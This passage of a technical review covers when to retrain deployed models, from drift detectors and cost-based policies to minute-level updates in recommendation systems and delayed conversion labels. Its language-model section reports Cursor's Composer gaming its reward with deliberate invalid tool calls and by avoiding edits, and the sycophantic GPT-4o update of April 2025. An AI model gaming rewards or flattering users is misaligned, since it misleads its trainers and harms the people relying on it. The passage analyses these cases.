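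On the card transactions that Dasari screened but did not use in the main study, ADWIN raised too many alarms instead of too few. It used up its budget before the drift in 51 of 54 test configurations. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which makes the stream of errors volatile. ADWIN's guarantee against false alarms assumes independent results with a constant error rate, so some of these alarms may have correctly detected short bursts of fraud. Retraining would still have been wasted if the burst ended before the new model was ready.

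At the longest of the three main latencies, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps with a budget of 20, but each retraining took 520 steps. Every second retraining came due while the previous one was still running, so the simulator skipped it. This doubled the effective interval to 1,000 steps and cut the number of retrainings from 20 to about 10.

More generally, if retrainings can't overlap, the actual interval is the smallest multiple of the planned interval that is at least as long as the latency. A small delay can therefore double the interval. In the example above, making the pipeline 20 steps faster would have restored all the lost retrainings. Engineers can also avoid the problem by starting each retraining as soon as the last one ends, as the team with three-to-four-hour training runs did. In the example, that would give 19 retrainings instead of 10.

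Losing half the retrainings reduced accuracy surprisingly little. From the shortest to the longest of the three main latencies, scheduled retraining lost less than one point of accuracy under abrupt and gradual drift, because a single retraining on data from after the change recovers most of the lost accuracy. Under recurring drift, it lost 4.9 points. With the error threshold, accuracy rose with latency, from 49.3% to 71.7% under abrupt drift. False alarms could not start another retraining while one was in progress, so some of the retraining budget was left when the drift came.

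### What the simulation leaves out

The study is a single-author preprint that tests only linear classifiers. A small update after each example may work less well for a large neural network, which can lose old abilities as it adapts to new data. Dasari also added the artificial drift patterns to the real streams, so those streams are not entirely natural.

The most important assumption is that the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction, which allows the model that updates after every example to keep up. The shop's label delay covers 300,000 payments, 30 times the length of the artificial stream, so such a model would have received no labels before the simulation ended. Delay probably hurts alarms more than schedules, as Dasari also expects, because an error-based alarm needs labels first to detect the change and then to train the new model. The bank study discussed below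 ranks several detectors under a realistic delay.

The fixed budget also matters. A false alarm in Dasari's simulation uses up one of at most 20 retrainings, and a policy that has used them all can't respond to anything later. Real teams rarely face such a limit. They can usually pay for another retraining, so they have to decide whether it is worth the cost.

### Weighing staleness against the cost of retraining

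A cost-based policy retrains a model when the expected saving exceeds the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents one such policy, the "cost-aware retraining algorithm" (CARA). The paper gives the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, a drift detector will report it, but retraining would not help these customers.

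CARA therefore estimates how much the change affects the cases that the model has to predict, which the paper calls queries. For a query q, a model M and a batch D of labelled examples, it computes:

ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) Σ similarity(q, x) × loss(M, x, y)

The sum runs over the examples in D, and errors on examples that resemble the query count most. The staleness cost is the total of ψ over all current queries, computed on the newest data, minus the same total computed on the data the model was trained on. The subtraction prevents retraining when customers merely start asking harder questions, because both totals then rise and a new model would do no better.

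The model's owner then has to express the cost of retraining in the same units. If training takes five seconds and the owner would accept 150 wrong answers to save that time, the cost is 150. CARA has three versions. One retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining does, and the third on a schedule. Each version uses the setting that worked best on 25 past batches of data. The table shows how far the total cost exceeded that of the best possible sequence of decisions, which Mahadevan and Mathioudakis computed in hindsight. The figures are averages over a range of retraining costs. DDM is a drift detector that raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its earlier level.

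| Data | CARA, threshold | CARA, schedule | Never retrain | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 38% | 189% | 74% | 57% |
| Simulation, rule reverses every 10 batches | 18% | 16% | 141% | 163% | 72% |
| The same simulation, all queries in one small region | 16% | 105% | 191% | 306% | 106% |

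ADWIN and DDM did badly mostly because they retrained too often for the price. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained 20 times and the threshold version of CARA 2.4 times on average. The comparison favours CARA because the total includes CARA's own measure of staleness instead of actual errors. CARA was more accurate than the drift detectors, as the paper's abstract claims, only where the price of retraining was low. Averaged over all prices, ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three real datasets, by 14 points on forest cover (80% against 66%).

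The schedule did best in the simulation whose rule reverses every ten batches, but schedules came last of the three active policies under recurring drift in Dasari's study. The results differ because the intervals were chosen differently. Dasari divided the length of the stream by the budget, while CARA searched past data for the interval with the lowest cost. For a middle range of cost settings, that interval was exactly ten batches. A schedule can handle recurring drift if somebody knows how often the drift recurs. When the queries stayed in one region and the reversals mattered less, many scheduled retrainings were useless.

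### Forecasting the benefit of a new model

CARA measures how stale a model is now. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, argue that the decision should depend on future errors, because a new model will go stale too. They also criticise CARA for assuming that the data barely change and that the task stays equally difficult. For T periods, they minimise:

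total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + Σ (error rate of the serving model in each period)

The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. If α is 0.9, retraining once costs as much as a 90% error rate for one period.

A rough calculation is sometimes enough to rule out retraining. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between two models trained one period apart. Regol and colleagues prove that the best plan over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With eight periods, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, this gives 8 − 9.5, which is below one, so retraining is never worthwhile. The bound is loose, so it will often fail to settle whether retraining is worthwhile.

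For those cases they propose a forecaster called UPF, which fits a regression to the error rates of a few past models on later batches of data. The regression predicts a model's error rate from when the model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two and some measures of how far the data have shifted. It can also forecast error rates for models that don't exist yet. UPF then estimates the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the old model, each with a margin of uncertainty, and picks the option whose 95th-percentile cost is lower.

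On an electricity-price dataset, ADWIN at its usual setting triggered retraining about once regardless of what retraining cost, because it cannot take that cost into account.

| Policy | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.1 | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
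| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| CARA, schedule | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |

UPF came very close to the best plan when the cost of retraining was high. When the cost was low, UPF retrained less than half as often as it should have. Over the full range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower one on flight delays (2.275 against 2.287). UPF's largest gain was on photographs of wild animals, where its cost was 3.05, against 3.74 for the next best policy and 2.50 for the best plan in hindsight.

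In both studies, a new model takes over within one batch or period of the decision to train it, so the experiments do not cover slower pipelines. UPF could perhaps allow for a longer wait by forecasting errors from the date the new model would enter service, but Regol and colleagues did not test this.

### The case against fixed schedules

The clearest disagreement with Dasari is in Katz's *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026). Katz, who works at Airbnb, simulates a deployed model that stays frozen and a "shadow" model that updates in every period but makes no decisions. The learning debt is the difference between what the two models have learned, which Katz measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

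Some debt builds up even without drift because the shadow keeps receiving more data. Katz therefore subtracts the amount normal for a model of the same age and retrains when the remainder passes a threshold. This policy was cheaper than a tuned schedule in all 72 scenarios with drift, by about a third on average. CUSUM, an older kind of alarm, adds up small signs of trouble and goes off when the sum passes a limit. The debt policy was cheaper than CUSUM in 58 of the 72 scenarios, by 2.5% on average. Without drift, the schedule retrained 47 times in 200 periods, compared with 1.4 times for the debt policy.

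Several differences in design help explain why Katz and Dasari reach opposite conclusions. In Katz's simulation, a false alarm wastes one retraining but does not prevent later ones. Katz's alarms also compare the deployed model with the shadow, so a run of cases that are hard for both is less likely to trigger a retraining, whereas Dasari's alarms use only one model's errors. Katz tuned each policy on eight simulated histories per scenario and used 20 more to fit the adjustment for the model's age. An engineer who has seen only one or two real drifts can't tune an alarm this well, and an untuned alarm may behave more like Dasari's.

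The results also depend on the penalty for retraining. When Katz made it very low, the debt policy beat the schedule in only 48 of 72 scenarios and CUSUM in only 26. Dasari's results suggest that letting the shadow model make the decisions is a simpler solution in this case. Katz's penalty represents the validation and disruption that make companies reluctant to do that.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, make a weaker case against schedules. They replayed 1.35 million loans, year by year from 2010 to 2018, and compared yearly retraining with a selective policy that acts only when the inputs have shifted enough. After a moderate shift, the policy adjusts the predicted probabilities (recalibration) if they have become inaccurate. After a large shift, it retrains the model. If a retraining costs 5 units and a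 recalibration 1, yearly retraining cost 45 units. The selective policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which would cost 7 units. Rahman and Tabassum report 12, probably because they include the initial training.

Yearly retraining still gave the better model. Its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower, was 0.661, compared with 0.641 for the selective policy and 0.608 without any updates. The selective policy kept about 60% of the improvement for about a quarter of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the selective policy's performance varied less from year to year, but the difference was small and the confidence intervals overlapped. They also chose the policy's thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on, and they assumed that each year's defaults were known before the next year began. Solozobov puts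 this delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) includes label delays of up to ten batches. Its policy uses past rewards to estimate whether an update is worthwhile. On a stream of flight delays, the policy made about nine updates and reached an F1 score of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a schedule that updated roughly six times as often. F1 combines the share of predicted flight delays that are correct with the share of actual flight delays that the model catches. Delaying the labels made little difference.

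This is very weak evidence, because the underlying model had learned almost nothing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight will be late would give an F1 of about 0.30, better than any policy in the study. The average of the model's accuracy on late flights and its accuracy on punctual flights was 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

For teams without a simulator, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) offers a rule of thumb. If an unnecessary retraining costs $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day, retraining is worthwhile when the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. With a slow pipeline, the two days should be counted from when the new model takes over, because it can't undo earlier errors. At the shop, training, approval and rollout take 8.5 days. At these costs, and with labels for the new kind of fraud already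 in hand, retraining would pay for itself only if the fraudsters kept to their method for at least another 10.5 days.

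## Recommendation and advertising models updated within minutes

A short-video app rarely has to wait for labels, because a viewer watches a clip or swipes it away within seconds. Tastes, clips and adverts change within hours, so engineers let the model train continuously on the incoming clicks. Copying the new parameters to the machines that make the predictions is often the slowest stage of an update, though it takes almost no time in most other systems.

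Copying these models is slow because they are enormous. Most of a recommendation model is embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers (an embedding) for every user, clip and advert. To estimate the probability of a click, the model looks up the embeddings for one user and one item and feeds them into a much smaller neural network, whose parameters engineers call dense weights.

### Sending only what changed

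*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, TikTok's creator, built to shorten this lag. When the model scores an item, the system logs the inputs under a key unique to that request. The user's click arrives separately, and a program called the joiner uses the key to match it with the inputs, forming a labelled example. Recent inputs stay in memory, while older ones are kept on disk because a user may take days to buy something. Since most items get no click, the system trains on only a sample of the negative examples and later corrects the predicted probabilities to account for the sampling.

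Training machines update the parameters from this stream, and separate serving machines answer requests from their own copy. The models take up several terabytes. Replacing a whole copy would take too long and need twice the memory, so every few minutes the training machines send only the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, which comes to about 400 MB at 1,024 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number. The dense weights change much more slowly, so Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest. Serving day-old dense weights with fresh embeddings caused no noticeable loss.

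To find out how often the transfers should happen, Liu and colleagues used a week of public data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on five days of data, then replayed the other two in blocks. The model predicted each block before learning from it. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the model ranked clicked adverts above unclicked ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

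| Time between transfers | AUC with continued training | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

These figures fit the formula r(L + P/2) surprisingly well. Assuming no pipeline delay, shortening the update interval from five hours to one reduces the parameters' average age by two hours. This raised the AUC by 0.12, or 0.06 per hour. Shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes reduces the average age by another 15 minutes, which should add 0.015, and the measured gain was 0.02. At the same rate, instant transfers would add only another 0.015, so this experiment only weakly supports updating every minute.

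However, the loss does not grow at a constant rate over two days; it rises quickly in the first few hours and then levels off. The model without updates was 24 hours old on average and lost about 0.4 points compared with instant updates. At 0.06 points per hour, it would have lost about 1.4.

In a seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the AUC by 14% to 18% compared with batch training, at least 30 times the largest relative gain in the simulation. New adverts probably explain part of the difference, because a batch-trained model has no useful embedding for an advert that appeared after training. But Liu and colleagues do not say how old the batch-trained model was, so the result cannot show how much of the gain came from updating every few minutes instead of every few hours.

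Monolith also tolerates some old parameters. It backs up the training machines only once a day, so a machine that fails loses up to a day of learning. With 1,000 machines and a 0.01% chance of failure per machine per day, one fails about every ten days. If the app has 15 million daily users, each failure affects about 15,000 of them. Liu and colleagues found almost no loss of quality from these failures.

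### Training on the serving machines

Sending only the changed parameters stops working when too many of them change. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, measured a ByteDance system in which more than 10% of the embeddings changed within ten minutes. They apply this rate to a model at Kuaishou, another Chinese video company, whose parameters take up over 200 TB. Ten per cent of that is 20 TB, which would take more than 26 minutes to send over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. Changes would accumulate faster than the link could carry them. Several links in parallel would help, but the updates would also compete for bandwidth with users' requests.

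Sending only the largest changes reduces the traffic, but it leaves out many small changes that may matter together. LiveUpdate, a system by Yu and colleagues, instead trains a small correction on the serving machines, whose processors have spare capacity. At ByteDance, the utilisation of these processors peaked at about 20%.

The correction relies on the changes being similar to each other. Suppose a table W has one row of 16 numbers per user. LiveUpdate leaves W alone and learns two smaller tables, A and B. A has perhaps three numbers per user, while B has three rows of 16 numbers that all users share. The embedding for user i becomes:

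W[i] + A[i] · B

Each row of B is a direction in which embeddings can move, and A[i] gives the distance that user i's embedding moves in each direction. This is a low-rank update, and its rank is the number of directions, here three. It can't represent every change, but in two tables that Yu and colleagues analysed, three to six directions captured 80% of the variation in the training updates. LiveUpdate adjusts the rank as it runs and drops rows of A for users and items that rarely change. The extra memory is then about 2% of the size of the embedding tables.

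The update process has four steps:

1. Each serving machine keeps the inputs and labels from the last ten minutes of requests.
2. Idle processor cores use them to train A and B, and the next request already uses the result.
3. The serving machines periodically exchange the rows of A that have changed.
4. Every hour, the machines fetch a full update from the training cluster, because errors in the local corrections accumulate.

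LiveUpdate therefore avoids the frequent transfers but still needs the hourly one. Copying a full 200 TB model over a single 100 Gb/s link would take more than four hours, so a model of that size would need more links or a smaller hourly update.

Yu and colleagues tested the method offline on eight machines. They compared the average AUC over one hour, with updates every ten minutes, on two public advertising datasets and one from ByteDance. The table gives the percentage difference in AUC compared with sending every change.

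| Update method | Avazu | Criteo | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19 | −2.24 | −1.29 |
| Send the largest 10% of changes | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| LiveUpdate, low fixed rank | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| LiveUpdate, adaptive rank | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| LiveUpdate, high fixed rank | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.14 |

The gains of 0.04% to 0.24% are hard to interpret. A low-rank update contains less information than the full set of changes, so it should be slightly less accurate unless it arrives sooner. But Yu and colleagues ignored the other methods' transfer time in a related two-hour test, and LiveUpdate was still more accurate most of the time. Perhaps restricting the update to a few directions filters out noise. If so, the gain is not evidence that fresher parameters help, although a real system would also benefit from avoiding the transfer.

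How much a model's performance drops without updates is also uncertain. In the LiveUpdate test on the public Criteo dataset, the drop was 2.24% within an hour. In Monolith's simulation on the same dataset, it was less than half a point over two days. The LiveUpdate test started from a model trained on one day of data and the Monolith simulation from one trained on five, so updates in the LiveUpdate test probably helped partly by giving an undertrained model more data.

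### Old user histories and old models

A system can also be out of date because it stores intermediate results. Search advertising has to rank adverts within a few hundred milliseconds, which is too little time for a large model to read a user's whole history. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Yandex, a Russian search company, splits the work. A large neural network reads up to 8,192 of the user's past events in advance and stores a summary as a vector of 1,024 numbers. When the user makes a request, a smaller network combines this vector with the latest 100 events. Collecting the logs takes about a day, and computing and distributing the vectors takes about another, so the stored history is usually about two days behind.

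Ovchinnikov and colleagues measure the benefit by adding the network's click prediction to an existing ranking model and recording how much the log loss falls:

gain = 100 × (log loss without the prediction − log loss with it) / number of clicks

One point of gain is therefore a reduction of 0.01 in log loss per click. Dividing by clicks rather than adverts shown makes the figures look large. If users click on 5% of adverts, a gain of 15 points reduces log loss by only 0.0075 per advert shown.

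The combined system gained 11.7 to 15 points, depending on how the team trained it. The gain fell by 0.38 points when the user vectors were five days old, and by 3.40 points, roughly a quarter of the total, when the large network was six months old. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the vectors quickly. Yandex recomputes a user's vector after each click on an advert and refreshes the rest once a week.

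However, the comparison covers five days for the vectors and six months for the model. If both losses grew evenly, accuracy fell by 0.076 points per day with old vectors, four times the rate of about 0.019 with an old model. The refresh policy is still reasonable because either loss is small over a week, and the greater risk is leaving the model without retraining for months.

How quickly stored results go out of date also depends on what the system stores. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) examines systems that cache a model's outputs, such as finished lists of recommendations. By the time a list appears, the viewer may already have watched its first title. Lists score higher the nearer the top they place the right title. On one task, using old lists lowered this score by at most 4%, but on another it fell by 31% after 24 hours and 41% after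 48. Yandex's smaller network receives the latest events, so it probably avoids much of this loss.

### Purchases that arrive days after the click

Many advertisers care about purchases (conversions), which can come days or weeks after a click. LiveUpdate's ten-minute store of examples would miss nearly all of these purchases. A system that trains immediately has to label each click before anyone knows whether the user will buy. Such systems usually record a negative and add a positive later if the user buys.

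The same problem affects clicks on a smaller scale. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana et al., 2019) describes how Twitter recorded every advert as unclicked until a click arrived. Suppose users click on 100 of 1,000 adverts. The model receives 1,000 negative examples and then 100 positive ones, so the click rate in its training data is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, instead of 10%. In general, a true rate of p becomes q = p/(1 + p) in the data, and engineers can recover it as p = q/(1 − q).

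This formula works only after the positives have arrived. A new campaign has many recent negatives and few late positives, so its estimate may be far too low. Waiting for the positives avoids the false negatives but makes the model older. Ktena and colleagues report that even a five-minute delay in updating could be very damaging, but they give no figures. In live tests, their corrections raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% compared with the uncorrected method.

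For purchases, the wait is much longer. Suppose 1,000 people click on an advert and 100 of them buy within 30 days, 30 of them in the first hour. A model trained on labels from the first hour learns a purchase rate of 3%, while one that waits for complete labels learns the right rate a month late. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, combine the two sources. Their method, used at Kuaishou, treats the early rate as a product:

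rate in the first hour = rate in 30 days × share of buyers who buy in the first hour

The model learns the early rate from recent clicks and the share from purchases as they arrive. Dividing an early rate of 3% by a share of 30% gives the correct 10%. The share is hard to estimate because buyers can seem faster than they are. If an advertiser began yesterday, for example, every purchase so far happened within a day of the click. TWICE corrects for this by estimating how many likely buyers clicked at each earlier time.

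*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) divides the waiting period into windows and predicts a separate probability of a purchase for each. In the example, 3% buy in the first hour and 7.2% of the rest buy later, for a total of 1 − 0.97 × 0.928, or about 10%. The part of the model that covers the first hour can learn from clicks that are only an hour old. This approach performed about as well as an earlier method that weights early and late labels differently.

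Li and colleagues also measured how much the delay worsens predictions. On 174 million clicks from Kuaishou, a model that treated the labels after one hour as final reached an AUC of 90.76. A comparison model that received the eventual labels at the same moment, which is impossible in practice, reached 92.26. TWICE reached 91.85, recovering 73% of the difference. The 1.5 points lost to label delay are more than ten times the gain in Monolith's simulation from transferring hourly instead of every five hours. The datasets and tasks differ, but for purchases, correcting the labels probably improves predictions more than making transfers more frequent.

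In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic, TWICE raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. Predicted conversions rose from 96.1% to 99.0% of the actual number. The old model already corrected for delayed labels, so these gains are only the improvement over that correction. Each hourly update takes 29 minutes to prepare and train.

Refunds add a second delay, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction because a sale counts as a success until the customer returns the product. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, by predicting the purchase rate and the refund rate separately. If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and customers return 20% of purchases, the net rate is 8%. Luo and colleagues argue that daily updates are too slow because the rates change from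 hour to hour, with a large drop after midnight. But a drop that happens every night is recurring drift, and a model that takes the hour as an input could learn it without updates.

### How small errors change an auction

Prediction errors in advertising cost money because they can change which advert wins the auction to be shown. Suppose an advertiser offers $20 per purchase and the true probability of a purchase is 2%, so showing the advert is worth 40 cents. If the model predicts 1.6%, the advert enters the auction at 32 cents and loses to a rival worth 35 cents. The advertiser misses a potential customer, the platform loses five cents and the user probably sees a less relevant advert.

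If the model predicts 2.4%, the advert enters the auction at 48 cents and beats a rival worth 45 cents. The platform again loses five cents on average, because the advertiser pays only for purchases. If the advertiser paid for each click instead, it would bear most of the cost of an overestimate.

These amounts are tiny, but Kuaishou's advertising system handles billions of requests a day. An average loss of one hundredth of a cent per request adds up to $100,000 over a billion requests. Yu and colleagues project that LiveUpdate's small accuracy gains could raise revenue by 1.6% to 4.1%, but they used other companies' results to convert accuracy into revenue and ran no live trial. The 1.9% in Kuaishou's test is better evidence that modest improvements in prediction matter.

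Delayed labels affect some advertisers more than others. A travel agency whose customers take two weeks to decide collects more false negatives than a mobile game that people install at once, and a new campaign has few late purchases to correct them. These uneven errors can change the ranking of adverts, whereas underestimating every advert by the same 4% would leave the ranking unchanged and do little damage. The platform can measure its own loss by running two models side by side, but a small advertiser has no easy way to know that it lost auctions because the model undervalued its adverts.

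## Language-model products updated from their users' reactions

A programmer accepts or ignores a suggested line of code within seconds, so companies that make coding tools get feedback about as quickly as advertising platforms do. But a user's reaction is only indirect evidence that a language model's output was good, whereas a click is what an advertising model predicts. When users' reactions don't match the quality of the output, frequent updates can make the model worse.

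### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor is a code editor built around language models. One of them, Tab, predicts the programmer's next action and displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The training uses reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

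The reward also has to discourage suggestions that nobody wants. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the probability of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion is then:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show no suggestion when p is below that level. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on factors such as the suggestion's length.

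The training system works out how to change the model's weights by comparing the rewards with the probabilities that the model gave to its own suggestions. This calculation is correct only if the current model made those suggestions. After each update, all the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions before it can update the model again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The update lag is short mainly because every update changes the suggestions users see and the training method needs reactions to the current ones, rather than because of drift in how people write code.

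Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but were interrupted less often. For example, if they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, the number they rejected would fall from 75 to about 54. The reward was designed to achieve this, and it is probably a real improvement. But the figures are Cursor's own, and Jain does not report whether programmers worked faster or wrote better code.

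### Rewards that Cursor's agent learned to exploit

Composer, Cursor's agent model, edits files and runs commands by itself. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a similar loop:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).
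2. Cursor's software converts these responses into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, in case it has become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the loop starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, and users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor measured the gains in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These figures are again self-reported, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the test's size or length.

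Cursor originally discarded any example in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, whereas a discarded example contributes 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

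In the other exploit, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This was harder to recognise because clarifying questions are often desirable. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor chose the threshold at which doing nothing becomes the better option. Composer's reward had no such threshold, and the share of responses with edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the decline and changed the reward.

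Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploitation is a greater risk with live users than in simulation, but also more likely to be noticed, because real users complain while a simulated test only records a higher score. The argument has some merit, but the rewards already came from users' responses and failed to penalise either behaviour. Engineers found the problem with the clarifying questions by monitoring a separate number, the editing rate. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* also describes unexpected reward exploitation without live feedback, in training on artificial tasks where automated tests determine the reward.

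The label delay will probably grow as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect users' feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. Clearer feedback could then produce a better model, even with a longer lag.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changes the models in ChatGPT much less often. By spring 2025, it had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model, in about a year. The April update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a timeline on 2 May in *Expanding on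 what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored use, and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed ChatGPT's standing instructions (the system prompt) |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

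The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but OpenAI did not isolate its effect.

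Several checks could have stopped the release. Offline tests, which run the model on a fixed set of prompts, gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. Suppose 20% of questions contain a mistaken belief. Users approve of 60% of answers that correct the belief and 80% of all other answers, including those that wrongly agree. A model that always corrects the belief then gets 76% approval, while a flattering model that always agrees gets 80%. A larger test would still favor the flattering model, with greater statistical confidence, and faster retraining would produce that model sooner.

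Accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned OpenAI. The company says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, a technology news site summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers put more weight on the A/B test, in which users of the new version came back more often. In both accounts, staff noticed a problem that the metrics did not show.

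The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The Decoder does not attribute these cases specifically to the April update, so they are weak evidence about the harm done in those few days. The company's chief executive had started receiving worrying emails about such conversations in March, which suggests that the problem was older than the update.

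### A prompt change, a rollback and a new model

Changing the system prompt took hours at most and, by OpenAI's account, reduced much of the harm one to two days before the rollback was complete. The rollback took longer because OpenAI had to move a huge amount of traffic without causing new faults. It was the right remedy because the update itself was the mistake. Both remedies were quicker than noticing the problem, which took two days of monitoring after the release.

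Neither remedy removed sycophancy altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that prompts are easy to change but have less effect than further training, and The Decoder reports that the restored version was also sycophantic. OpenAI made a more thorough correction with GPT-5 in August, over three months later, by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If OpenAI used similar scoring methods for training and evaluation, these figures may overstate the improvement, because a model can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects.

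OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try updates early, announce even small changes, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the A/B test looks good. Later documents show some of these changes. The GPT-5 system card reports sycophancy scores, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an update of 3 October 2025, adds further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the model.

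Publishing these scores doesn't show whether a bad score would stop a release that users like. The pressure that had favoured the April update remained. According to The Decoder, OpenAI restored a warmer tone in October because users missed it, and aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Models that change their own training data

When programmers accept a model's suggestions, those suggestions become part of the code they are working on, so the model changes its own future inputs. Jain's training formula accounts for the different suggestions an updated model makes, but not for their effect on the code.

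Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The resulting change in the data looks like ordinary drift to the engineers, so they retrain, but each new model shifts the data again. Hospital models can also distort their own training data, as a later section explains.

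Let θ stand for the model's parameters. At each retraining, engineers choose the θ that would have had the lowest average loss on the data produced under the previous model. Three quantities determine whether this process is sure to settle down:

- The sensitivity, e, limits how strongly the model affects the data. If θ changes by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most e. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
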